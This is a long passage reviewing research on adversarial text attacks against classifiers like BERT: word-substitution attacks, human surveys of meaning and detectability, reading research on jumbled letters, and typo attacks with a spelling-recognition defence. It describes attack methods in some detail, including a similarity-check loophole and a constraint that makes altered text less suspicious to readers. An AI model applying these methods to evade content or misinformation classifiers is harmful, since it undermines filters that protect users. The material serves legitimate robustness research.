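People judged PWWS's replacements to be about as good as TextFooler's in isolation, but much worse in context. We would expect this if PWWS often picks synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, so these judgements support the thesaurus study on this point. People accepted 13% of PWWS's replacements in context, close to the 16% to 20% that Chiang and Lee counted as right-sense synonyms.

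People accepted 24% of TextFooler's substitutions, but WordNet listed only 4.1% as synonyms for any sense of the original word, and another 5.0% were other forms of the same word. WordNet therefore seems too strict for attacks based on embeddings, because some of their replacements are acceptable but not listed as synonyms. It can also be too lenient, since, as Chiang and Lee acknowledge, a listed synonym may not fit the surrounding words. They tested only English, but expect similar problems in other languages where attacks use the same methods.

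Human judgements depend on the instructions. In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that "bad" could replace "good" without changing the meaning of a sentence. The researchers then added a note explaining that two words can fit the same sentence and still mean different things. They also rejected workers who gave strange answers to test questions.

An altered text usually contains several substitutions. Hauser and colleagues counted it as valid only if every one of them was acceptable, and estimated the share of such texts as

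$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of altered texts with $i$ substitutions and $q$ is the share of acceptable substitutions. With TextFooler's 24%, a text with one substitution has a 24% chance of being valid, but with three the chance is $0.24^3$, or about 1.4%. Averaged over real texts, the estimate was about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. This is the basis for their claim that between 96% and 99% of the adversarial examples do not preserve meaning.

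The formula treats the substitutions as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this probably makes the estimate too high, since readers become less forgiving as changes accumulate. But good substitutions may cluster in texts whose words have close synonyms, which would make the estimate too low. In the extreme case where each text had only good or only bad substitutions, 24% of TextFooler's texts would be valid.

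Acceptance rates are higher when readers judge whole texts. Herel and colleagues had readers compare 100 of TextFooler's successful texts per dataset with the originals. The readers accepted 43% of film review sentences, 39% of hateful tweets, 27% of offensive tweets and 8% of Yelp reviews, calculated by dividing the attack's success rate after this check by its rate before. Herel and colleagues asked a more lenient question, namely whether the two texts had a "similar meaning". They say that up to 70% of examples should be discarded, but their Yelp figures imply 92%. The acceptance rate for long texts, which need more substitutions, is closest to the estimate by Hauser and colleagues.

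### Whether BERT is robust after all

Hauser and colleagues went on to argue that BERT is much more robust than the attack papers suggest. Part of their evidence concerns a loophole in the version of TextFooler they used. After each substitution, it compared the new text with the previous version instead of the original. The required similarity of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees between the two vectors. Two steps in the same direction could add up to 57 degrees, a similarity of only 0.54, and still pass every check. (Chiang and Lee list TextFooler as comparing each text with the original, so implementations may differ.)

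Hauser and colleagues closed the loophole and then raised the thresholds. These are the success rates against an ordinary BERT classifier:

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.878, compared with previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.878, compared with original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, compared with original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
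| 0.8 | 0.90, compared with original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The first change alone removed most of the successes on AG News. But the 49.2% figure on Yelp does little to show that the model is robust. The figures could be lower because strict thresholds remove bad substitutions, or because they also remove good ones. Hauser and colleagues criticize TFAdjusted for removing good substitutions, noting that people accepted some with similarities below its limits. An attacker with better filters could use those words.

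They also report attack success rates below 5%, but only with a defence that retrains the model and averages its outputs over several randomly altered versions of each text. The attacks could not query the full defended system, so this result is weak evidence of how well the defence would hold up against an attacker who could.

A substitution can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. The judges in the TextFooler paper gave most altered film review sentences the original label, so the classifier is still wrong about many texts that fail as paraphrases.

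*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) reports that for 89.9% of the IMDB reviews tested, at least one combination of substitutions fooled BERT. For about 91%, however, a random combination would leave BERT's answer unchanged more than nine times in ten. BERT was thus robust to accidental changes of wording but not to an attacker searching for the rare combination that works. The stricter experiments show that such a search succeeds much less often when the substitutes have to be good, but they don't show that it always fails.

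Carelessly designed software may not be the only reason for the poor substitutes, since people also seem to find it hard to change a classifier's answer without changing the meaning. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) had people try to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing words. Their texts preserved the sentiment less well than the algorithms' texts and looked about as natural.

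### Newer attacks and newer filters

TextAttack, the software library that many of these studies used, now carries a warning about quality, and its *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends thresholds derived from human evaluation. Some recent papers are less careful. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025), which presents an attack on large language models, describes neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings as "previously vetted" synonyms. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) tests a detector of AI-written text by swapping in random WordNet synonyms, and assumes that this largely preserves the meaning. Guo and colleagues concluded from their volunteers' labels that their 2026 attack preserves the original meaning, but a labelling task cannot establish that.

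Herel and colleagues built a better filter, using an encoder made from seven classifiers trained on labelled data so that words with opposite effects on a label end up far apart. The encoder gives "so good" and "so bad" a similarity of 0.63 instead of 0.90. With this filter, TextFooler fooled the model and still satisfied readers on 36.7% of Yelp reviews, up from 7.2%. Some of the seven classifiers were trained on Yelp and film reviews, which probably helped on tests using those reviews. The encoder also gives "so good" and "so tasty" a similarity of 0.95, which suggests that it measures sentiment more than meaning.

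Other researchers have replaced similarity scores with direct judgements by a model. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* uses a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task in which a reversed meaning counts as an error. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates altered texts for testing, used Llama 3.3, a language model far more capable than the encoders of 2018, to compare 313 pairs of texts. The model's scores for preserved meaning were 1.00 for formatting changes and 0.74 for word changes.

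Automatic scores can still differ sharply from human judgments. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that replaces words with a masked language model's suggestions or deletes them. It fooled almost every classifier tested more than 90% of the time. Its texts scored 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic measure of preserved meaning in a fact-checking task, against a classifier trained to resist attacks. Human judges in a competition found that only 7% of the attack's texts kept their meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. All of the judged texts came from the same task, and 96% targeted the same classifier. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the substitutions caused most of the changes in meaning and that the deletions caused much of the nonsense.

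## Surveys of human readers shown altered text

Most designers of these attacks asked few readers or none about the altered text. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 16 earlier studies and found that eight had two to six participants and three had none. In 2023 they surveyed 378 people about nine word-level attacks. They left out character-level attacks, which they considered easy for people to detect and for spelling checkers to reverse.

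### What 378 readers thought of nine attacks

The altered texts came from attacks on classifiers of film reviews (IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes) and business reviews (Yelp). All were at most 50 words long, and all had fooled the classifier. The questionnaire had three parts:

1. Readers saw ten texts one at a time, five altered and five unrelated originals. They labelled each as positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and chose between "written by a human" and "computer-altered". If they chose the second, they also marked the words they thought had changed.
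2. They saw four more altered texts, with the number of changed words in each, and had to pick exactly that many.
3. They saw the same four texts beside the originals and judged whether the changes had added grammar errors and whether they had kept the meaning.

About half of the 378 readers came from the survey platform Prolific, and the rest answered advertisements on LinkedIn and university networks. The group included 136 native or bilingual English speakers and 183 people with professional proficiency in English.

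Readers correctly labelled 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. The paper's summary says that people would put 28.14% of altered texts in a different class from the original. But readers also mislabelled 11.22% of the originals, so the alterations account for about 17 percentage points of the errors.

Readers marked 60.33% of the altered texts as computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the originals. With equal numbers of each, these rates make 69% of answers correct, almost the same as the 69.2% that Morris and colleagues found for TextFooler.

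In the first part, readers found 45.28% of the altered words, but this figure covers only texts they had marked as computer-altered. If we assume readers who did not mark an altered text would have found none of its altered words, the rate over all altered texts is about 27% (0.60 × 0.45), close to the 30.1% for TextBugger's readers.

Readers who knew how many words had changed found 52.38% of them. A reader picking that many words at random would have found about 23%, since the attacks in this part of the survey had changed roughly 23% of the words in an average text.

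Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately sampled texts ranging from very few changed words to 40%. From their counts, the average in the first part was about 24%, and more than a quarter of the judgements concerned texts with over 35% of the words changed. Suspicion rose with the share of changed words, so the 60% figure would probably be lower for attacks that change only a word or two. Validity and detectability showed no such relationship.

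### Fluent attacks that change the verdict

The nine attacks failed in different ways. The table includes FGA and IGA, two later versions of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack, and a greedy attack that Volodymyr Kuleshov and colleagues published in 2018. Clarity and preserved meaning are average ratings on scales from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Attack | Given the original label | Thought computer-altered | Altered words found, number unknown | Clarity | Meaning kept |
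|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 35.1% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 45.4% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 30.3% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 46.7% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 50.3% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 57.6% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 45.0% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 47.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
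| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 53.2% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | 3.44 | – |

BAE and CLARE fill blanks with words that suit the sentence, and readers found their texts among the least suspicious. But readers gave these texts the original label only 55.4% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Readers gave TextFooler's texts the original label nearly as often as they did the unaltered texts, although they thought a computer had altered most of them and rated their meaning as only partly preserved.

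FGA looks best overall, but the comparison favours it because it and the other genetic attack could change at most 20% of the words, while the other seven attacks could change up to 40%. Even so, readers suspected FGA's texts more than twice as often as the originals.

Readers' command of English made little difference. People with professional proficiency marked 64.6% of the altered texts as computer-altered, more than native speakers (57.0%) or people with limited proficiency (54.8%). Native speakers were only slightly better at finding the altered words (48.4%) than people with limited proficiency (42.7%).

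### Unclear meaning, and a doubtful result about grammar

Suspicion depended strongly on how clear readers found a text.

| Clarity of the altered text | Thought computer-altered |
|---|---|
| Not clear | 86.8% |
| Barely clear | 75.7% |
| Almost clear | 56.7% |
| Very clear | 25.5% |

Readers were thus hardly more suspicious of the altered texts they found very clear than of genuine reviews. However, the same person answered both questions about a text within about a minute, so a general impression that something was wrong with the text could have lowered the clarity rating and raised suspicion.

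Dyrmishi and colleagues asked readers, "Does the text respect grammar rules?" Those who answered "yes" marked the altered text as computer-altered 44.6% of the time, and those who answered "no" did so 73.0% of the time. "Yes" should mean that the text contained no errors, so readers who perceived errors were much more suspicious. Dyrmishi and colleagues instead took "yes" to mean that the text contained errors, and so reported that perceived errors did not increase suspicion.

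Two other odd results make sense if the paper reversed these answers. Of the nine attacks, BERT-Attack apparently had the fewest errors when readers saw its texts alone (23.7%) but the most when they saw them beside the originals (55.4%), while CLARE went from the most (53.8%) to the fewest (16.4%). Readers also seemed to report fewer errors in texts with more changes, although LanguageTool found more errors in those texts.

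A coding mistake therefore seems likely. Anyone could check this against the individual answers in the public dataset, which Dyrmishi (2023) released as *ACL_2023_Human_Study_Adversarial_Text.7z*. Until someone does, the survey is poor evidence that readers forgive bad grammar, although *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a later blog post about the study, repeats the original conclusion.

### Suspicion on a scale from 1 to 5

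In the yes-or-no votes Morris and colleagues collected, five of ten judges thought a computer had altered a genuine review that described "a formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue". When TextFooler changed the end of another review from "really rather special" to "really rather singular", nine of the ten still thought it was genuine.

Tonni and colleagues used their scale from 1 (human) to 5 (computer-altered) to capture such doubts in a single rating. They altered each of 603 sentences from film reviews, averaging about 21 words, with four attacks. The character-level attack, by Pruthi and colleagues, swaps, deletes or adds letters or imitates typing slips. The readers were experienced crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who saw one sentence at a time and never two versions of the same sentence.

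| Text | Average score | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 2.05 | 17% | 61% |
| Genetic attack (synonyms) | 2.23 | 21% | 66% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 2.24 | 21% | 65% |
| Character-level attack | 2.55 | 30% | 76% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% | 75% |

All the averages were on the human side of 3, the "uncertain" score. Readers rated the misspelled sentences and BAE's sentences significantly more suspicious than the originals. The differences for the two synonym attacks narrowly missed significance, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.07, so the survey doesn't rule out that readers can tell those texts from genuine ones.

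Readers in this study found misspellings more suspicious than synonyms. Tonni and colleagues had not expected this, because people misspell words all the time. One reason may be that readers learned from the instructions that a computer algorithm had altered some sentences "in terms of changes in characters, words, etc." to fool another computer system. This could have made them suspect typos they would otherwise have taken for ordinary mistakes. Even so, they gave 60% of the misspelled sentences a score of 1 or 2.

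Readers often disagreed about individual sentences. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and Tonni and colleagues measured how far their scores $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ lay from the middle one, $\tilde{k}$:

$$\delta = \frac{|k_1 - \tilde{k}| + |k_2 - \tilde{k}| + |k_3 - \tilde{k}|}{3}$$

For scores of 1, 2 and 4, the median is 2 and $\delta = (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1$. Perfect agreement gives 0, and the worst possible disagreement gives 1.33. The average was 0.61, which Tonni and colleagues describe as a little under halfway. Three readers who drew their scores at random, in the same proportions as the real scores, would average about 0.70, so the real readers agreed only slightly more than chance on what looks suspicious. Three native speakers outside Mechanical Turk gave a similar figure, 0.65, so careless crowd workers probably don't explain the weak agreement.

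The averages are more reliable than the individual scores because each average combines hundreds of ratings. The survey can show that readers are more suspicious of misspelled sentences as a group than of originals, but it provides little evidence about how they would react to a particular sentence.

### Why the two surveys disagree

In the first survey, readers thought 60% of altered texts were computer-altered. In the second, readers gave only 27% of altered texts a score of 4 or 5. Tonni and colleagues suggest that the results are closer if every score above 1 counts as some degree of suspicion, which raises the second survey's figure to 71%.

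It also raises the figure for the originals to 61%. By that standard, readers suspected most of the genuine reviews, and the gap between altered and original texts was 10 percentage points, compared with 39 in the first survey. It is also odd to count a score of 2 as suspicion, because it meant "probably written by a human". The gap is largest with the cut-off between 2 and 3, where the figures are 36% for altered sentences and 24% for originals. That 12-point gap is still far below 39, so the surveys' findings on how well readers can tell the two apart conflict whichever cut-off is used.

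The number of changed words is the most likely reason. Tonni and colleagues report the average word overlap between the original and altered sentences, and their figures imply that the attacks changed only about 6% to 12% of the words, or one to three words in a sentence of 21. In the first survey, the average was about 24%. Readers in that survey were more suspicious of texts with more changes, so its texts should be easier to recognise as altered.

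The surveys differed in other ways that could also matter:

- **The mix of texts.** Half of the texts in the yes-or-no question were altered, compared with four-fifths of the sentences in the second survey. Readers who expected an even split might have given the benefit of the doubt to many altered sentences.
- **The preceding questions.** Dyrmishi and colleagues asked about sentiment, grammar and clarity before asking who had written the text, which made people read it closely. The crowd workers gave only a suspicion score.
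- **The readers.** Each participant in the first survey judged five altered texts in isolation. The crowd workers rated batches of about 50 sentences and could take as many batches as they liked.

Neither survey varied these conditions one at a time, so we cannot say how much each contributed.

The two surveys rank BAE and TextFooler in opposite order. Readers in the first suspected BAE's texts less often than TextFooler's (50.6% against 61.5%), while those in the second rated BAE the most suspicious of all and TextFooler among the least. Tonni and colleagues say they do not know why. The amount of change probably does not explain it, because the two attacks changed similar shares of words within each survey. Present evidence does not settle which of the two makes more natural text.

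### Telling readers what to look for

Tonni and colleagues tested how much readers' suspicion depends on instructions by telling readers in a smaller survey of 750 sentences, correctly, that more of the sentences were computer-altered than real.

| | Told nothing about the mix | Told that most were altered |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 2.05 | 2.42 |
| Misspelled sentences | 2.55 | 2.70 |
| All altered sentences | 2.42 | 2.64 |

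They conclude that the instruction made little difference, because the ranking of the attacks was much the same. But it raised the average rating for untouched reviews by 0.37, making them look as suspicious as altered ones had in the main survey, which lacked the instruction. The gap between altered and untouched reviews also narrowed, from 0.37 to 0.22. These figures are rough, because the smaller survey had only about 150 ratings of originals.

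Both surveys told every reader that computers had altered some of the texts. People browsing reviews or opening email get no such warning and are reading for another purpose, so they would presumably suspect fewer texts, both altered and genuine. Neither survey included an unwarned group to measure this.

In real life, altered texts are also rare, which affects what a reader's suspicion is worth. Suppose a share $p$ of all reviews on a website are altered, and readers are as suspicious as in the first survey. The share of suspected reviews that really are altered is then

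$$\frac{0.603\,p}{0.603\,p + 0.214\,(1-p)}$$

If half the reviews are altered ($p = 0.5$), 74% of the reviews that readers find suspicious are altered. If only one in 100 is altered, the figure falls below 3%, because far more genuine reviews than altered ones look odd. Readers who reported every suspicious review would then mostly report innocent people. Their suspicion could still hurt an attacker, since a fake review fails whenever its reader distrusts it, even if that reader also distrusts genuine reviews.

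The texts in both surveys were short reviews in English, and many genuine film reviews are oddly written. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that grammar errors may matter more in professional or formal writing, where they are rare. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks* adds that the 2023 survey predates the recent surge in large language models, whose fluent text may look far less suspicious. The results therefore apply to attacks that swap words one by one, not to whole passages rewritten by a language model.

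### Predicting suspicion, and using the prediction in an attack

Attacks already check how similar an altered text is to the original, but passing this check does almost nothing to make the text less suspicious to readers. Tonni and colleagues compared readers' suspicion scores with 11 automatic measures of similarity and found almost no relationship. The strongest correlation was −0.14, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 means a perfect one.

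They then trained a program that predicts the readers' scores by averaging the predictions of two models. One is a version of BERT that takes the sentence as input, and the other uses 322 numbers, including the share of words changed, counts of grammar errors, word embeddings, the outputs of programs that detect adversarial text, and a suspicion score from OpenAI's GPT-4.

The predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with the readers' scores, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation. This is modest, but readers who disagree so much with one another are hard to predict. The program did best on originals (0.50) and misspellings (0.49), and worse on TextFooler (0.37), the genetic attack (0.22) and BAE (0.15). GPT-4's own scores were more like a detector's than a reader's. For example, it gave a genuine review a 4 because the phrase "yawning with admiration" seemed contradictory.

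An attack can use predicted suspicion scores to check automatically whether a text looks suspicious, as it already does for meaning and grammar. Tonni and colleagues added a constraint to TextFooler that rejects any text with a predicted suspicion score above 2.5. Without the constraint, the attack changed "the skirmishes for power waged among victims and predators" in one review to "the intermingled for power waged". With the constraint, it produced "the struggles for power realized with victims and predators", which is clumsy but grammatical.

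They tested the constraint on 23 sentences for which TextFooler's usual output had a high predicted score. Five crowd workers compared the usual output with the constrained version of each sentence and chose the one that seemed written by a person. The majority preferred the constrained version for 18 sentences and the usual output for five. The average suspicion score fell from 2.61 to 2.26, about the average for TextFooler's texts in general.

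This is encouraging for attackers, but the test was small and covered only cases with plenty of room for improvement. The constraint removed some of TextFooler's worst results. Nobody has shown whether it would help with its ordinary results, or how many attacks would fail if every altered text had to meet it.

### Which changes stand out beside the original

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, showed crowd workers the original text together with TextFooler's version, with the changed words in colour. The workers rated how close the two were from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). Because the colours showed every change, the study measured perceived similarity, not whether readers would notice the changes.

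The average closeness score was 2.94 for 603 film review sentences and 2.82 for 1,800 customer reviews from the website Trustpilot. Readers had also rated the film sentences for suspicion, so the two judgements can be compared. About 69% of TextFooler's versions received a suspicion score of 1 or 2, but only 42% received a closeness score of 1 or 2. Many altered sentences can pass as human writing and still say something noticeably different from the original.

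Tonni and colleagues suspected three kinds of change of being especially jarring, and looked for them in the Trustpilot reviews.

| Kind of change | Example | Sentences | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | "the us and china" became "the us and porcelain" | 100 | 3.12 |
| Word forms that do not fit | "technical salesperson" became "technician salesperson" | 598 | 2.84 |
| Words from another language | "next full years bill" became "next holistic aged lois" | 22 | 2.78 |
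| All sentences | | 1,800 | 2.82 |

Changed names stood out most and were the only type of change with a statistically significant effect. Replacing a name with a synonym can produce nonsense, as when "China" becomes "porcelain" in a sentence about importing cables. Changed word forms made hardly any difference, although Chiang and Lee had criticised the stricter version of TextFooler for producing so many of them. There were too few foreign words to say much about them.

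Names have only a small effect on these ratings, since all three kinds of change together explained less than 1% of the variation in scores. Most of what makes an altered review seem different must be something else, perhaps the number of changes or what a particular word contributed to the sentence.

Tonni and colleagues then added constraints against all three kinds of change and re-attacked the 449 reviews whose altered versions had scored 4 or 5. New ratings were better for 247, and the overall average fell from 2.82 to 2.54. These figures exaggerate the benefit. When raters disagree as much as they did here, some of the worst-scoring texts will do better the second time because their first rater was strict. The new average also counts a review's new score only where it was better, and otherwise keeps the old one. A fair test would have shown new raters both versions of all the reviews.

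### When people choose the substitutes

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, 43 crowd workers chose the substitute words themselves. They could replace single words in a film review but not add or delete any, and they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each change they saw how confident the classifier was, and colours showed which words it relied on most.

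The workers made at least 15 rounds of changes to each of 170 reviews, and four algorithms attacked the same reviews. New readers then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the altered reviews from 1 to 5. The figures for naturalness and queries cover only successful attacks that preserved the review's sentiment.

| Who chose the words | Fooled the classifier | Of those, kept the sentiment | Drop in naturalness | Queries per text |
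|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 11 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 515 |
| Particle swarm | 100.0% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |

People fooled the classifier in about half of the reviews, but many of their successes also changed the sentiment. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only about 28% of the reviews ended up as valid adversarial examples, compared with about 92% for TextFooler. The difference in naturalness between the human texts and each algorithm's was not significant. (The genetic attack's negative figure means that readers found its texts slightly more natural than the originals, which is probably chance.)

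One review called a film "one of the dullest movies" its writer had ever seen. A worker changed "dullest" to "simplest" and "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind", and readers rated this version 4.3 for naturalness, against 4.5 for the original. TextFooler's version, which replaced "dullest" with "neatest", scored 4.0. Readers still rated the TextFooler version as very negative, presumably because the rest of the review made the writer's opinion obvious. BAE's version used "liest", a word fragment, and still scored 3.7.

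For these ratings, readers judged how natural a review seemed, without having to choose between a human and a computer as in the survey. TextFooler's texts still lost two-thirds of a point, so readers notice their awkwardness even when they don't have to decide whether a machine was involved. Naturalness also fell as the share of replaced words rose, in line with the results of Dyrmishi and colleagues.

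The comparison is not entirely fair to the workers, because they had a few dozen attempts at most, while the particle swarm needed about 141,000 queries per text. The workers needed 11 queries for each successful text that kept its sentiment, far fewer than any of the algorithms. But their poor result was probably not due to a lack of skill with language, since researchers with experience in the field succeeded even less often at the same task.

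The restrictions seem to be the main obstacle. In practice rounds, the workers fooled the classifier 86% of the time when they could replace words without having to preserve meaning or grammar, and 80% of the time when they wrote a deceptive review from scratch.

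## Reading research and spelling correction: why misspellings stay visible

Character-level attacks rely on readers to work out the intended word from a misspelling. The usual justification comes from research on jumbled words, which many people know from a message that spread online in September 2003. The message claimed that "it deosn't mttaer in waht oredr the ltteers in a wrod are" as long as the first and last letters stay in place, and attributed the finding to Cambridge University.

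Matt Davis, a researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, knew of no such work there and traced the idea to Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham. Rawlinson had found that randomising the middle letters of words had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding. He later recalled one fast reader who noticed only four or five errors on a whole page of muddled text.

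The message is easier to read than most jumbled text. In its sentence about how "the rset can be a toatl mses", 8 of the 15 words are spelled correctly. Short words such as "the" and "you" cannot change under the rule, and they keep the grammar clear. Most of the displaced letters have moved only one place, the new spellings sound much like the old, and the context makes many words easy to guess. A later page, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *The 'Cambridge email'*, uses the same rule to turn the opening words into the harder-to-read "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery". Some jumbled sentences have several solutions. "The sprehas had ponits and patles" could be about sherpas with pitons and plates, or shapers with points and pleats.

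### What jumbled letters cost a reader

In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tested the claim with 30 students at the University of Durham. The students read 80 sentences while an eye tracker recorded where they looked and for how long. In the jumbled versions, two neighbouring letters were swapped in every content word longer than four letters, which was about 40% of all words.

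| Position of the swap | Examples | Words per minute | Slowdown | Fixations per sentence | Fixations that went back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | could, solve, problem | 255 | – | 10.4 | 15.0% |
| Inside the word | cuold, slove, probelm | 227 | 11% | 11.4 | 17.6% |
| End | coudl, sloev, problme | 189 | 26% | 12.6 | 17.5% |
| Start | oculd, oslve, rpoblem | 163 | 36% | 13.0 | 21.5% |

(A fixation is a pause of the eyes on one spot. The manuscript gives the first slowdown as 12%, but 227 is 11% below 255, and 11% is the figure that Davis quotes.)

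Even the mildest swaps slowed the students down. At 255 words a minute, a word takes 235 milliseconds. Internal swaps added about 29 milliseconds per word on average, or roughly 73 per misspelled word if those words caused the whole delay. The same calculation gives about 330 milliseconds per misspelled word for swaps at the start of words. A reader might well overlook a delay of 73 milliseconds but would be much more likely to notice one of 330.

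Replacing letters slows reading more than reordering them does. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which "pncblem" for "problem" doubled reading time, "prkylem" tripled it and "fyoblem" quadrupled it. These examples change two letters per word, so a single wrong letter probably slows readers less. HotFlip, for example, mostly replaces letters, which the message about jumbled words doesn't cover.

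The Cambridge researchers explain the difference with a model in which readers gather just enough evidence to identify a word. A reader who has recognised the letters r, e, a and d, but cannot tell whether they spell "read" or "raed", can stop looking because only "read" is a word. A wrong letter is evidence for the wrong word, whereas a swap keeps all the right letters. Readers in the model can also tell that "raed" is not a word, which explains how a misspelling can be both readable and visible.

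### Understanding a misspelled word and noticing it

The students answered comprehension questions with high accuracy, although half reported a few words they had not understood. Neither result shows how many misspellings they noticed.

Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, repeated the experiment with young adults and people over 65. Both groups answered about 94% of the questions correctly. Swaps at the start of words slowed both groups the most, and internal swaps the least. Afterwards, the readers went through the sentences again and circled any words they did not understand. Of the 40 readers, 31 circled none of the jumbled words, and nobody circled more than two. This is strong evidence that people understand such words. But the readers knew beforehand that some letters might be mixed up, and they were not asked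 to circle words that looked wrong.

In a second experiment by Warrington and colleagues, a computer corrected each jumbled word as soon as the reader's eyes moved past it. The sentences still took longer to read, so the misspellings slowed readers on first reading and not only when they looked back.

Slower eye movements do not prove that a reader is aware of an error. Davis writes that people are "quite often unaware" of internal swaps, but gives no rate, and notes that the impression of difficulty may differ from what an eye tracker records. In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023) asked 211 Danish high-school students to skim two texts as fast as possible and underline any language errors. The students found 71% of the word-order errors and more than half of the errors in verb forms and gender, but only 33% of the misspellings.

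That figure is close to the 30% of TextBugger's alterations that crowd workers found. It may not favour attackers, though, because the Danish misspellings were typical student mistakes, such as "siste" for "sidste" ("last"), which sounds the same, and none were letter swaps. Larigauderie et al. (2020) compared typographical, grammatical and lexical errors and found that the type made a large difference, with readers detecting typographical errors best. In an example from Søby and colleagues, the French slip "toujousr" (for "toujours") attracts more attention than "essentiellemment", which has one "m" too many but sounds right.

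Character-swap attacks mostly produce errors inside a single word, such as "toujousr" for "toujours". According to *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, people find such errors more easily than errors that depend on the rest of the sentence, and background noise does not make them worse at finding them, which suggests that detection is automatic. The attacks also target the kinds of words that readers usually look at directly. *The 'Cambridge email'* reports that readers look directly at most words about 85% of the time, but at function words such as "the" and "of" only about 35% of the time. A typo in "the" would be easier to miss, but it would rarely change a classifier's output.

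### An attack built on reading research

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) bases the rules of an attack on the findings about jumbled words. The attack can swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, insert one, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard. It keeps the first and last letters unchanged and skips very common words and words of fewer than four letters.

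A one-edit attack tries each permitted edit in the sentence until the classifier's label changes. A two-edit attack keeps the edit that lowered the classifier's confidence most, then tries every edit on the remaining words. In one example, changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" made a classifier label a glowing film review negative.

The attacks mainly targeted a BERT classifier that labelled film review sentences with 90.3% accuracy. Each cell in this table gives the classifier's accuracy after one edit and after two. The last column shows its accuracy with the defence described below, which lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences to 88.3%.

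| Edits allowed | BERT alone | BERT with word recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 64.1% / 47.4% | 88.3% / 88.3% |
| Dropped letters | 59.2% / 39.9% | 81.1% / 79.5% |
| Keyboard slips | 54.3% / 34.9% | 78.8% / 76.8% |
| Inserted letters | 46.2% / 26.4% | 78.0% / 74.0% |
| Any of these | 45.8% / 24.6% | 75.0% / 68.0% |

One well-chosen typo was thus enough to bring BERT below the 50% expected from guessing.

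Swaps, the edits that readers cope with best, do the least damage to the classifier, probably because they give the attacker the fewest options. Under the rules, "beautiful" allows six swaps and seven deletions, but about 200 insertions. BERT cuts each misspelling into its own sequence of word pieces, so nearly every insertion gives the attacker another chance. A simpler classifier that replaced all unknown words with the same placeholder was less accurate than BERT on clean text but more accurate under attack, falling from 79.2% to 58.6% after one edit.

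To check that the edits preserved the sentiment for human readers, Pruthi and colleagues had people judge 50 altered reviews that had fooled the classifier and 50 unaltered ones. The sentiment was intact in 48 of the altered reviews and 49 of the unaltered ones. This is convincing as a small test of validity, but it did not measure whether anyone noticed the typos.

### Correcting the words before classification

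The defence from Pruthi and colleagues puts a word recogniser in front of the classifier. The recogniser reads the whole sentence, typos included, and outputs a correctly spelled word for each word it receives, and the classifier uses only that output. They trained the recogniser on film reviews in which they had misspelled words at random, and it can protect any classifier that handles similar text.

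The recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between, ignoring their order. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" therefore have the same representation, so swaps had no effect on the defended classifier. The other three edits change these counts, so the recogniser has to infer the word from what remains of it and from the context.

The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling a word it cannot identify: leaving it unchanged, passing it to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, or replacing it with the neutral word "a". They compared these with After the Deadline, an open-source spelling checker that takes context into account.

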